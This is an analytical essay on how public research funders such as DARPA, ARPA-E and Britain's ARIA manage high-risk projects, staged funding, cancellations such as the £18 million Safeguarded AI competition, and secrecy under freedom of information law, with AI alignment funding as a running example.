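DARPA's methods suit some kinds of AI safety research better than others. The agency's research on control, part of AI Forge, has an obvious customer in the military, while the main users of alignment research are AI companies, which can ignore a public funder's results and don't have to defend the funder before a legislature.

The Stanford project on Energy Conserving Descent could answer most of Heilmeier's questions. Its midterm exam is to show that the method works at meaningful scale. Its final exam would be to show that it produces safer models, but researchers disagree on how to test that. A contest might help with narrower problems. For example, one team could train a model to hide a harmful habit and others could compete to find it, which would give a result almost as clear as miles driven. But the desert hardly changed between DARPA's 2004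 and 2005 races, while AI models change every few months. If Irving is right about the sharp change beyond human ability, teams could improve every year without learning much about the systems that matter most.

Short terms may also suit alignment theory badly, because the work could take longer than any one manager's appointment. When a DARPA manager leaves, the agency often stays interested in the subject, and GAO found that this continuity helped new technologies reach users. AISI's Alignment Project lost its leaders after one round, and it could end up with DARPA's turnover but without the same continued interest in the subject.

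The episodes of 2003 raise a different concern for safety research, some of which would alarm people even if it succeeded, such as AISI's experiments on how chatbots persuade people. Tolerance for technical failure does not protect such work, and giving managers more discretion makes it more likely that nobody outside the program considers how it will look. DARPA has since required managers in neuroscience to consult an independent panel on ethical, legal and social questions when a project begins. Such a panel can leave decisions about scientific risk to the manager and concentrate on what the public will find objectionable. A panel that had reviewed the betting market's website before July 2003 might have removed the contract on Arafat.

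## Stopping projects early: ARPA-E and ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

An ethics panel can block an offensive idea before it starts, but most high-risk projects disappoint for scientific reasons, and only once the work is under way. Funders can limit their losses on these projects by paying in stages. A funder makes a small first award, agrees on milestones and dates with the researchers, and reviews the work every few months. After each review, it continues, changes or ends the project. Stopping a project early costs less than completing it, and the agency can present the ending as its own decision and explain its reasons.

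DARPA has relied on milestones to varying degrees since the 1970s, but outsiders have rarely seen its internal records. Two younger agencies offer better evidence. ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, let researchers analyze the project ratings from its first six years. Britain's ARIA publicly explained why it cancelled a competition worth nearly a third of its Safeguarded AI program.

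### What a funder gains by paying in stages

A funder that pays in full for all sixty risky projects from the earlier example, at a cost of 1 each, gets six successes on average.

Suppose the funder instead gives each project a fifth of its grant, then pays the rest only if the project passes a test. Of the projects that would succeed with full funding, 90% pass, as do 30% of those that would fail. Each project now costs on average about 0.49 of a full grant, so the same budget starts 123 projects and produces about 11 successes. The number of fully funded failures drops from 54 to about 33. The funder also ends about 79 projects early, and on average about one of those would have succeeded, though nobody will know which.

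The gain from staging depends on how well the test identifies eventual successes. If only 45% of them passed, staging would produce no more successes than paying up front. If the test were worthless, passing 30% of good and bad projects alike, the same money would yield about four successes instead of the six from paying up front, so the funder would do better to pay in full and skip the test.

Some economists doubt that close supervision suits exploratory work. Gustavo Manso argued in 2011 that strict termination rules suit the gradual improvement of a known technology, while people exploring something new need time and tolerance for early failure. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) cites a related finding that biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets them change direction freely, published more high-impact papers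 than similarly qualified scientists whose NIH grants fixed their aims in advance.

Azoulay and colleagues reply that agencies like DARPA keep the freedom to explore but give most of it to the program manager, who sets the goals, picks the teams and can tolerate failures along the way. If so, the manager's willingness to take risks limits how adventurous the research can be.

### What ARPA-E's ratings show

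Congress directed ARPA-E to act quickly in starting projects and in ending or reshaping those that miss their milestones, according to *Insight Issue 2* (2022), a magazine from the cable maker Prysmian. An official who ends a failing project can therefore defend the decision by pointing to the law, which few grant officers can do.

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review by the US government's main scientific advisers, gives the most detailed account of how the agency uses this power. ARPA-E's awards averaged $2.3 million and lasted from six months to four years. Before work began, the team and its program director negotiated technical milestones. Every quarter the team reported its progress and the director rated the project green, yellow or red. Green meant the project was on track, yellow meant the team had missed milestones but could recover, and red meant it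 had missed a critical milestone and might not recover.

Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analyzed these records as consultants to the review. Program directors gave a green rating in 55% of project quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. ARPA-E ended 25 projects early, and all but three were rated red at the time. The review gives two figures for the number of completed projects, 234 and 440, so the share ended early was either 11% or 6%.

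Directors decided these cases without a fixed rule. If ARPA-E had ended every project at its first red rating, it would have stopped 39% of them. Directors often waited instead, and 34% of the projects rated red in one quarter had improved to yellow or green by the next. They could also find out why a team had missed its target. For example, the milestone might have been too ambitious, or the lead researcher might have been ill. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. This probably undercounts the projects whose milestones changed, because the database did not record a revised target as a change.

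The quarterly reviews produced more extensions than cancellations. On average, ARPA-E added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its schedule, which fits poorly with such agencies' reputation for ruthlessness. An extension can be a sensible response to good news or a way to put off an unpleasant decision, and the averages don't show which was more common.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), a later article based on ARPA-E's internal data, found that staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had cut back were less likely to produce early results, such as papers or patents, than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. The simplest explanation is that staff cut the weaker projects, but losing half its budget can also ruin a sound project, because the team has to abandon work it had planned around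 the full amount. Separating these explanations would take a set of similar projects that nobody cut, and no such set exists.

At ARPA-E, 70% of projects changed program director at least once, and those projects were no more likely to end early than the rest. This does not support DARPA's belief that new managers end stalled work more readily. It also gives less reason to worry that a project suffers when the official who championed it leaves.

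All these numbers come from one agency's early years, and everyone who analyzed them worked on the review. The director who rated a project also recommended whether to end it, so a director who had lost faith in a team could rate its project red before recommending that it end. The evidence shows that a civilian agency can regularly stop projects and record why, but nobody measured whether stopping them protected anyone from blame.

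### ARPA-E's political history

Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007 but gave it no money until 2009, when it received $15 million and then $400 million from the economic stimulus law, according to an audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026). The same law created the loan program that backed Solyndra. Despite the Solyndra scandal, Congress raised ARPA-E's annual budget from about $180 million to $275 million in December 2011, less than four months after the company went bankrupt.

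The small size of ARPA-E's grants probably helped it keep Congress's support after Solyndra failed. Solyndra's loan guarantee was worth about as much as 230 average ARPA-E awards, so none of the agency's failures could have produced a headline figure that large. Congress may also have seen a clear difference between funding research and backing a factory. The episode is therefore only weak evidence for the value of stopping projects early.

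The more serious threat came from the Trump administration, which proposed closing ARPA-E in 2017, arguing that private investors were better placed to pay for such research. Congress instead raised the agency's budget by 5% to $306 million, as Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* reported. The National Academies' review, published during this dispute, found no signs that the agency was failing, according to MIT Technology Review's *Scientific panel concludes ARPA-E is working*, and advised against reforms that would push it toward easier, short-term results. The administration proposed closure again in its later budgets, and Congress kept increasing the agency's funding.

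Donald Trump's second administration proposed cutting ARPA-E's funding by 57% in its fiscal 2026 budget, according to the Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), which lobbies for research spending. The agency's emphasis has also changed. *ARPA-E Innovations Summit 2026 Highlights* (The Fusion Report, 2026) noted that nuclear fission and fusion featured prominently alongside batteries at the agency's 2026 conference, after federal energy policy turned away from renewables.

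In August 2026 the National Academies published a second review of ARPA-E, which Congress had requested in 2020. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that ARPA-E had by then given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, and that at least 173 companies had formed as a result and raised a further $15.2 billion from private investors. The reviewers urged Congress to keep the funding reliable. Some of those companies would have raised money anyway, so the $15.2 billion overstates ARPA-E's effect. *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* (Physics Today, 2020) describes an earlier study that compared 25 start-ups from the agency's first group of awards with 1,262 others and found that the agency had had limited success in moving its technologies toward the market.

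Good termination records could not have settled ARPA-E's dispute with the White House, which objected to the agency's purpose, not to any failed project. The agency survived because legislators wanted its research. To protect its projects from politics, ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of each year's new projects, often three years' worth, in case its next budget is zero. DARPA can pay year by year because nobody expects Congress to abolish it. ARPA-E's method makes a project's survival depend less on the next election, but it leaves little money for longer plans.

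### ARIA cancels an £18 million competition

ARIA, whose founding law limits ministers' involvement, had designed Safeguarded AI so that advanced AI could help run things like power grids and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" system would check the AI's work and allow its use only with mathematical guarantees of safety. In the £59 million program, some teams would build the mathematical tools, one organization would develop the machine learning, and others would apply the results.

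ARIA also funded the machine learning part in stages. In spring 2025 it invited bids for small first awards, which funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. In June it opened the main competition, for a single grant of £18 million, to anyone. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required the winner to be a nonprofit based in Britain, with strong security and a board bound to act in humanity's interest. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and show pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders. In August ARIA was still encouraging new teams to apply by the October 1 deadline and offered strong ones a meeting with program staff, according to its *Phase 1 Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

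Shortly before that deadline, ARIA canceled the competition. David Dalrymple, then the program director, gave the fullest explanation in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 28, 2025). He said that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, supported this. Many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund now seemed likely to appear in commercial models anyway.

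Dalrymple told two colleagues that the competition would more likely than not end with no winner. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that ARIA could stop it that late. The chief executive agreed during a call. ARIA did not date these conversations, but the published timetable places them before October, about two months before the public explanation.

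The reasoning is plausible. In its call for proposals, ARIA had already asked applicants to predict their progress while allowing for general improvements in AI, so it had seen the risk that such improvements would make the work unnecessary. In 2025, off-the-shelf models could write programs with machine-checked proofs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, though only 27% in another, according to a benchmark ARIA later cited. But the explanation comes from the people who made the decision. An expectation of no winner could also mean that the early bids were weak, and the interview does not cover their quality.

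Six months later, Nora Ammann, the program's former technical specialist and by then its director, rewrote its plan and gave a second reason. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explained that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach had become less likely, so the program would aim to make society more resilient by helping people build provably secure software and infrastructure. Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had gone to the mathematical tools. These are meant to let AI agents produce proofs that a small, trusted program can check, so that people can rely on the result without trusting the AI that found it.

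ARIA was open about the cancellation. The program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, still lists the competition, marked as cancelled. Neither the interview nor the new plan mentions how many teams were preparing bids, whether ARIA compensated them, or what the teams with first awards did next. ARIA kept its £18 million, but the applicants could have lost months of work, since the call had asked for long proposals, outside pledges and, ideally, written commitments from future employees.

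The cancellation also left gaps in the rest of the program. Under the old timetable, the machine learning organization would have approved the requirements for the tools in May 2026 and taken over the finished code in 2027. The program is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann's plan lists the tools' long-term maintenance among its open questions.

In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call on cybersecurity, described in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The call offers three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build critical software whose main security properties a computer can prove. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds and verifies for six weeks, a separate group attacks the result for one week, and the team spends the last week reviewing the attack and agreeing on its next target with ARIA. If general AI progress made a target trivial, the program would lose two months, whereas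 the cancelled grant would have committed it for two years.

ARIA also seems to have learned to protect applicants from wasted effort. It limits proposals to five pages, so a late cancellation would waste much less work. It warns on the program page that it may make no awards in a given round, pause the call or close it early.

DARPA ended its betting market the day after two senators attacked it, and the technical reasons it gave looked like an excuse. ARIA's account mentions no outside pressure, and its director was willing to say that events had overtaken the original plan. An agency's reasons for stopping a project are easier to believe when it stops before anyone is angry. Until the tools are in use, no one can judge whether the new work is better than what the £18 million would have bought.

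### When a missed milestone is only an excuse

An agency that can easily stop projects can also stop the controversial ones first to avoid possible embarrassment, and call it good management. This anticipatory blame avoidance would leave almost no trace, because the records would show only a project that fell behind.

The Energy Department gave critics reason to suspect something similar in October 2025, when it cancelled 321 awards totaling about $7.56 billion, including some from ARPA-E. Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that opposed the cuts, reported in *The High Cost of Retreat* that most of them fell on states and districts represented by Democrats. According to C3 News Magazine, Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that the projects had missed milestones and had other faults.

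ARPA-E's ratings show why that reply proves little. Its directors rated 45% of project quarters yellow or red, meaning the team had missed a milestone, and only 9% of projects stayed green throughout. If any missed milestone is enough to justify ending a project, an official who wants to end a particular one can nearly always find grounds.

Funders can guard against political terminations by writing down narrow grounds for stopping a project before the work starts. An agreement can name the two or three milestones that could end the project if missed, and perhaps the outside events that would make it pointless. The funder can then publish how many projects it stopped on each ground, and in which subjects. ARPA-E's record can be checked for political influence because the agency rated projects before deciding which to terminate. If most terminated projects were rated red, and most red projects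 on politically sensitive subjects got as much time to recover as other red projects, politics probably played little part. The Department of Energy could answer its critics by publishing the same comparison for the 321 awards it terminated.

Many of the department's awards contained a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end an agreement without showing that the recipient did anything wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *When Ambition Meets Reality* found that the clause was optional and that some staff strongly objected to it. Offices generally kept it because following established procedure seemed the safest way to avoid trouble with Congress or the inspector general. This made the awards easier for a later administration to cancel.

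ARIA's cancellation would not fully pass this test. Dalrymple's surprise that stopping was possible suggests that nobody had set out in advance what would justify it, and ARIA went from one published reason to two after the cancellation. In the warning on its program page, ARIA reserves the power to stop but does not say when it would use it. One sentence in the June call would have been enough, for example that ARIA would cancel if general-purpose models reached a specified score on a named test before October. Applicants could then have judged the risk themselves.

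No written list of grounds for stopping a project can include every good reason, so a funder that may act only on its list will keep paying for some hopeless projects. An agency could allow unlisted reasons but require someone other than the program manager to approve them and publish an explanation. This would slow down only the unusual cases.

### Milestones where nobody trusts the test

Milestones also tempt researchers to choose work that a reviewer can measure. ARPA-E could set a clear target for batteries, with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA method works only for missions with measurable goals and intermediate steps. They doubt that it would suit the BRAIN Initiative, an NIH program to revolutionize the understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure that understanding.

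Alignment research is more like brain research than battery research. If a funder had set the Sparrow team a milestone of having its model answer factual questions without racist remarks, the team would have earned a green rating before the racist poems appeared. In terms of the staged-funding example, such a milestone may be close to a worthless test, in which case stopping projects early loses more successes than it gains. A team that expects a review every quarter will also prefer problems that yield a result every quarter.

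Better milestones solve part of the problem. ARPA-E program directors are supposed to ask what a team learned, as well as whether it hit the target. Barnes's debate experiments would have failed a milestone of showing that honest debaters win, but met one of finding out whether they win and, if not, why. Adam Russell, who helped set up ARPA-H, calls this kind of result "intelligible failure" in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. But nearly any honest effort meets such milestones, so they help a funder explain a failure more than they help it decide what to stop.

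A funder can also decide whether to stop a project based on changes outside it. ARIA could consider whether the work would still be needed without judging whether any team could do it. Alignment funders could check every six months whether the models a project studies still resemble the ones people use, and whether someone else has already solved the problem. This would catch projects that outside developments have made unnecessary, which are common in AI, without grading researchers on a test that people don't trust.

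Funders of theory may do best to make modest grants and let them run. The Alignment Project's grants averaged about £450,000, so ending one halfway would save about £225,000 and might break up a team that took months to assemble. Early stopping is most useful for large awards with clear technical targets, and the £18 million competition was far larger than anything in the Alignment Project.

ARIA's new direction shows how strongly funders can be drawn to measurable work. Proof checkers and hackers trying to break in both give definite answers, and Dalrymple cited faster feedback as one reason for choosing software security. The choice is easy to defend because AI is quickly improving at hacking, but verified software does not give an AI system the right goals. Ammann acknowledges that how useful AI agents are to the program still depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and says the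 program will keep monitoring whether alignment methods hold up as models improve. Another funder will have to pay for much of the alignment research.

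## Legal protection, distance from ministers and secrecy

ARIA's staff could drop an £18 million competition after a few conversations because they did not need a minister's approval. DARPA earned that kind of freedom over decades, and ARPA-E has to win over Congress every year. To give ARIA this freedom sooner, British ministers wrote it into the law that created the agency, before it had made any grants that could be criticized.

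### What the ARIA Act protects

Section 3 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, on "tolerance to failure", allows ARIA to "give particular weight" to the possible benefits of research that "carries a high risk of failure". In the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), officials at BEIS, the business ministry that then sponsored ARIA, predicted that the agency would fully achieve only a small fraction of its goals. ARIA staff can cite that forecast when they have to explain a failed project, although the notes are not part of the law and Parliament did not endorse them.

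The section uses the word "may", so the Act permits a high risk appetite but doesn't require one, although ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, wrote in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026) that the agency's risk appetite remains high "as the ARIA Act mandates". A future board could back only safe projects without breaking the law. The section protects officials who take risks from the charge that they misused their powers, but nobody can use it to make cautious officials take more risks. It also doesn't stop newspapers from calling a failed project a waste of money.

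Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA until ten years after the Act passed, which means February 2032. To dissolve it after that, they must consult the agency and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. Ten years is a short time for this kind of research, especially because ARIA did not formally exist until January 2023 and approved eight of its 15 programs in the year to March 2026. If each program had an independent 10% chance of a clear success, there would be a 21% chance that all 15 failed. A well-run ARIA could therefore reach 2032 without a clear success. The rule also does not bind Parliament, which can repeal the Act at any time.

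The Act does not guarantee ARIA any money. It lets ministers make grants to the agency and attach conditions, including repayment, so a government that opposed ARIA could withhold its funding without abolishing it. So far this has not happened, and the government increased its commitment to ARIA in the 2025 Spending Review.

Ministers can give ARIA orders only where they consider it "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". BEIS gave the example of telling the agency to stop an activity or end a partnership. This exception is narrow for research on plants or materials, but it could apply more widely to AI safety. A minister embarrassed by a project on breaking through an AI model's safeguards could plausibly, and perhaps correctly, call it a security risk.

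Ministers can also influence ARIA through appointments. ARIA's chair appoints its executives, and ministers can block a choice only on security grounds. But ministers choose the chair and most of the other non-executive members, and can remove them on any grounds they consider appropriate. A minister could therefore make ARIA more cautious over time by appointing a cautious chair. There is no sign of this yet, since in September 2025 the Labour government reappointed Clifford, the chair whom the Conservatives had chosen.

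### A risk appetite in three parts

ARIA's board reviews its risk appetite every year. In its 2025–26 report, ARIA sorted the risks it faces into three levels:

| Appetite | Kinds of risk |
|---|---|
| High | Strategic delivery; the results of programs and projects |
| Medium | Budgets, commercial dealings, communications, reputation |
| Low | Health and safety, security, fraud and other financial losses, breaking the law, damage to the environment |

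A funder that says only that it tolerates failure is hard to defend, because the promise seems to cover fraud and carelessness as well as disappointing experiments. One bad case can then discredit the whole idea. ARIA's split risk appetite, which accepts failed research but not misused money, lets it defend a failed project and condemn a misused grant without contradicting itself. A funder looking for large results has to accept failed experiments, but it gains nothing by losing money to fraud. The same distinction mattered in earlier scandals. Republicans pressed harder over Solyndra once emails suggested corruption, and the Texas cancer agency got into trouble for skipping reviews rather than for backing bad science.

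A low appetite for misconduct does not guarantee that none will occur. ARIA supports more than 200 research teams, so even if each had only a 0.2% chance of a scandal, there would be a 33% chance of at least one. ARIA reported no confirmed fraud in 2025–26, and the one case it investigated turned out to be an error. It also promises to operate "strictly in accordance with all laws at all times", but two weeks before the 2025–26 financial year began, a regulator found it in breach of one. Critics can easily use an absolute promise against an agency, so ARIA would be safer promising to report every breach and what it changed afterward.

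A single project can fall under more than one level of risk appetite. A proposal can be scientifically bold, which ARIA welcomes, and also likely to cause public anger, which it tolerates only moderately. Staff could reject it to protect the agency's reputation while ARIA truthfully reported a high appetite for scientific risk. ARIA has partly anticipated this problem. It says its reputation should reflect its boldness, and it lists the failure to maintain its risk-taking culture first among its strategic risks. Anyone on the staff can also challenge why ARIA does what it does. ARIA's commitment to risk-taking would be easier to check if it published how often staff made such challenges and what resulted.

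In 2025–26 ARIA spent £152.3 million against a limit of £183.9 million, leaving 17% unspent. In many public bodies an underspend looks like poor management and can lead to a smaller budget next year, so officials hurry to commit the money before the year ends. Money committed in a hurry tends to go to established applicants who have proposals ready. ARIA says it does not try to spend up to its limit because it wants to be free to expand, change or stop programs as evidence comes in. It used that freedom when it changed course in Safeguarded AI.

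In January 2026 ARIA forecast that it would spend about £150 million, plus or minus £15 million, and it came close. But only two months of the financial year remained, so the forecast was not hard to meet. The gap could also reflect slow contracting at a young agency that had spent only £30.7 million the year before. ARIA classes its budget as a medium risk partly because an underspend affects what the rest of its sponsoring department and the Treasury can do. ARIA needs the department and the Treasury to stay patient, but no law requires them to.

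### The exemption from freedom of information law

Britain's Freedom of Information Act requires public bodies to give the information they hold to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. Governments normally add new public bodies to the Act's list of bodies it covers. According to Democracy for Sale, a newsletter that investigates money and influence in politics, ministers left ARIA off. Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, came up with the idea for the agency and wanted it to have "extreme freedom".

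In March 2021 the government said it would exempt ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act to spare a small body with little administrative capacity the work of answering requests. Because the exemption was made before ARIA had any projects, it could also work as anticipatory blame avoidance by keeping future failures from public view, though ministers did not give that as a reason.

In May 2021 the news site openDemocracy asked BEIS for the evidence behind the decision, and BEIS refused. The Labour opposition urged ministers to "immediately publish" any such evidence, according to openDemocracy's *Labour calls on government to come clean in secrecy row*. Tom Brake, a former member of Parliament who headed the campaign group Unlock Democracy, thought the most likely reason for the department's reluctance to explain its logic was "that there is none". The Information Commissioner, who enforces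 Britain's information laws, ordered BEIS to release the evidence in April 2022. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2022), which quotes Brake, the relevant material was a limited amount of text in three documents that also covered other subjects. BEIS argued that some of it was not evidence, only commentary on the decision and on how interested groups would receive it. The commissioner ruled that it did count as evidence, and that the public had a strong interest in an unusual decision about a large sum of money.

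BEIS also argued that disclosure would stop officials from speaking frankly. The commissioner was not convinced, partly because he expected ministers and advisers to be robust enough to withstand scrutiny, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2022). He also noted that DARPA, the model for ARIA, had always been subject to American freedom of information law.

The government released the documents in 2022. Experts said in openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) that the contents "confirm how weak the government's case is", though the site had fought for the release and was not a neutral source. But in November the commissioner let the department withhold emails and instant messages that ministers and their offices had exchanged about the exemption, according to the ICO's *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy* (2022).

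In December 2021 the House of Lords voted 134 to 126 against putting ARIA under the Act. Labour's leaders in the Lords, then in opposition, supported the change. By July 2025 Labour was in government, and the science minister, Lord Vallance, who had earlier sat on ARIA's board, told peers there were no plans to make it. He said that other countries had failed to copy the American model because they kept their agencies on "too short a leash" (Hansard, 2025).

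Vallance also said that ARIA had spent 300 hours over a few months answering requests under a separate law on environmental information. If that was three months, it comes to about 1,200 hours a year, or roughly three-quarters of one full-time job at an agency with 86 staff. Freedom of information requests would add to this, and one peer warned that someone using AI could produce 100,000 questions in half an hour. But the Freedom of Information Act already lets public bodies refuse requests that are vexatious or too expensive to answer, which limits the burden.

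Some people who know research funding dislike both freedom of information law and ARIA's exemption from it. In *Freedom of information rules are a poor tool for scrutinising research funding*, John Womersley calls many of the objections to the exemption knee-jerk, but says he would still not have exempted ARIA. "A blanket exemption just looks bad," he wrote.

### Did secrecy prevent blame or attract it?

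ARIA was not exempt from the Environmental Information Regulations, a separate law that Britain kept after leaving the European Union. In August 2024 Peter Geoghegan and Lucas Amin of Democracy for Sale used the regulations to ask who had received money under Scoping Our Planet, which funds better ways to measure the climate. ARIA replied that this was not environmental information. It kept to that position after an internal review, but named six recipients.

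ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) records that the regulator told ARIA the information was environmental, and that ARIA released nearly all the rest in February 2025. The law allows 20 working days for a reply, and ARIA had taken more than six months, so the regulator ruled in March that it had broken the law. The regulator let ARIA withhold some technical details of two projects because competitors could have used them. The Campaign for Freedom of Information had argued in 2021, in a statement published by Statewatch, that the law already protected commercial secrets and research interests, and the equivalent protection worked in this case.

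The disclosed information was harmless, covering 11 grants worth a little over £5 million in total for work such as sensors and climate models. The embarrassment came entirely from the refusal. In Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025), a former government lawyer who specialized in freedom of information called ARIA's reply "ludicrous". The minister then had to defend ARIA's handling of the request in the House of Lords, even though the law had given him no say in that decision. England's education secretary had similarly had to answer for the independent examination boards.

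ARIA's Exploring Climate Cooling program is a harder test because its subject is controversial. It funds research on geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate to counter warming. News reports in April 2025 put its budget at £50 million. Many scientists warn that such research could distract governments from cutting emissions. When someone asked for information about the program, ARIA first pointed to its website and then, after an internal review, supplied copies of the project proposals. It said the program was too new for it to hold anything more detailed. ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026), the regulator's decision of May 18, 2026, accepted that explanation and rejected the complaint.

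ARIA lost when it resisted disclosure on a dull subject, but won after disclosing its proposals on a highly controversial one. Other differences between the two requests may have affected the results, since ARIA had probably learned from the first ruling and the requesters may have wanted different things. Still, the comparison suggests that secrecy caused the trouble, because the articles and parliamentary question that followed the first dispute were only about ARIA's refusal to answer.

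Under the decision rule, secrecy makes outsiders less likely to notice a failure but increases the blame if they find out. If secrecy halved the share of failures blamed on an official but doubled the blame for each, the risky project's score would stay at −0.22. The official would probably also lose some credit, because people tend to discount good news from an agency that hides things.

Openness did not satisfy the opponents of geoengineering, and probably nothing in ARIA's records could, because they object to the purpose of the research. They fear that if it succeeded, governments might find it easier to put off cutting emissions. The Act's tolerance of failure is therefore no defense, just as DARPA's tolerance of failure did not help its betting market. ARIA's distance from ministers is more useful here, because ministers can order it to end a program only on security grounds. The government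 also raised its commitment to the agency within months of the reports about the program, but that may have been because ministers approved of the research or had other reasons to like ARIA, so the increase cannot be credited entirely to the Act.

ARIA has a committee that considers ethics and social responsibility, with advisers who help select projects. The committee met twice in 2025–26, although under ARIA's risk framework it reviews such risks three times a year. For a program like this one, the missing meeting is more useful to ask about than a late reply to a journalist.

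ARIA already publishes the names of the projects it funds, so the exemption does little to hide failed grants and mainly hides how ARIA chose them. Scoping Our Planet chose 11 of its 140 applicants, and only the records of the other 129 could show whether the agency turned down bold ideas to avoid trouble. Without the exemption, confidentiality rules would probably still protect the rejected proposals, but ARIA could release scores and reasons without names. The exemption makes it harder to detect the caution that the Act was meant to prevent.

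### Sharing the cost with other funders

A public funder can also distance itself from a failure by funding research jointly, as AISI did when it brought foreign governments, companies and charities into the Alignment Project. Blame is harder to assign when many people took part in the decision, as they did here.

The effect of joint funding on an official's choices depends on how the partners divide the credit. Suppose five funders share the risky project from the earlier example, and critics who blame officials for 40% of failures spread that blame evenly. If each funder also gets only a fifth of the credit, the safe project still ranks first, as it did when an official handed the decision to a panel. But funders seldom divide credit evenly, since each can announce that it funded a breakthrough. If each gets the full credit and a fifth of the blame, the risky project scores 0.36 and the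 safe one 0.18, so the official would choose the risky one. Joint funding may therefore encourage risk-taking where an ordinary committee would not, because each funder can claim full credit for a success.

Sharing a fund with other governments also protects its budget. A minister who leaves a fund shared with Canada and Australia has to explain the decision to both governments, and the remaining partners can keep the work going. The FTX Future Fund's grantees had no other partners to rely on when their only backer collapsed. The protection is weaker if the partners all joined for the same reason, such as excitement about AI, because they might then all leave at once.

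When a government, a company and a charity fund research together, nobody clearly answers for a bad grant. The government can say that the experts chose it, the company that it only contributed money, and the charity that the government ran the process, and all three statements may be true. A fund can avoid this by naming one body responsible for every award and publishing who had a vote.

Company money, such as OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project's funding, can also raise the suspicion that industry is choosing its own critics. ARIA has close ties to industry too. Google DeepMind provides AI tools to ARIA's researchers, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis advises the agency, and a senior executive of a sister company sits on ARIA's board. Democracy for Sale has also criticized Clifford for having nearly 500 outside interests in the technology sector. None of this shows that anyone steered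 a grant, and ARIA publishes its board members' declared interests. But a funder with such ties needs to be able to show how it handled them in a particular decision, and under the exemption, outsiders cannot make ARIA do so.

Freedom of information law covers AISI, but not ARIA, because AISI belongs to a government department. A journalist could therefore use the law to ask AISI about an Alignment Project grant but not to ask ARIA, even though ARIA was one of the project's founding partners. Partners in a joint fund should expect that if one of them refuses to answer, the public will judge them all by that refusal.

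### The democratic objection

Every protection for honest risk-takers can also protect people who deserve blame. When the House of Commons debated ARIA, the Scottish National Party's Owen Thompson called for "more oversight, not less", because high-risk funding needed safeguards against corruption (News Media Association, *NMA Calls On Peers To Bring ARIA Into FOI*). Research Professional News (2021) reported a peer's warning that ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law would "engender mistrust". Accountability is a more basic objection than trust. Taxpayers pay for the research and bear some of its risks, so they are entitled to know who made a decision and, if it was a bad one, to remove them or the ministers who appointed them.

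Hood, whose classification of blame avoidance is used throughout this subject, thought blame could be useful as well as a nuisance, because it can pin down responsibility. Fear of blame discourages officials from funding strange ideas, but it also discourages them from funding friends. An agency with no reason to fear blame would lose both effects, including a check on favouritism that is worth keeping.

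High-risk research makes this problem worse because failure is normal. If nine projects in ten fail anyway, a careless or corrupt choice looks the same as an honest one that failed. People can tell them apart only by reading the records of who reviewed the proposal, what they objected to and why someone overruled them. The trouble in Texas emerged because people could establish that no proper review had taken place. An outsider who suspected the same thing at ARIA would have to hope that the agency volunteered the information.

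ARIA's defenders can fairly point to several checks on it. The National Audit Office audits its accounts, ministers can demand information from it, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate complaints. ARIA also publishes its grant recipients and running costs, and Vallance claimed that it publishes more information than almost any other body in the world. These checks should catch theft and illegal spending, but they are much less likely to show why ARIA preferred one proposal to another, which is where favoritism would appear.

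The objection is therefore strong against secrecy and weaker against the rest of the Act. If ministers cannot order ARIA to fund a project, ARIA's leaders cannot blame ministers for funding it. This independence makes it clearer who is responsible, provided the public can see what the leaders decided. DARPA was subject to a freedom of information law throughout the years when it became famous for tolerating failure, although it is larger than ARIA and can classify some of its work. The British government could put ARIA under the same kind of law without changing its tolerance of failure, its ten-year protection or the ban on ministerial orders. ARIA would probably need only a few more staff to answer requests.

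## Choosing and judging projects as a portfolio

ARIA's program directors can choose an unusual project and point to a law that allows for failure. For most public research money, outside experts score each proposal, a panel discusses the scores, and the funder pays for proposals from the top of the list until the money runs out. Even if every official involved is brave, the result can still be cautious, because each proposal is judged on its own and a project that will probably fail is hard to defend that way. A funder that wants high-risk research has to change how it picks projects, and then get auditors and legislators to judge those projects together.

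### How ordinary review filters out risk

Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on a ten-point scale. The first gets 9, 9 and 3, and the second gets 7.5 from everyone. The second has the higher average, 7.5 to 7, although two of the three reviewers thought the first was outstanding. Franzoni and Veugelers (2026), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, point out that new ideas provoke more disagreement than familiar ones, so any rule that rewards consensus works against them.

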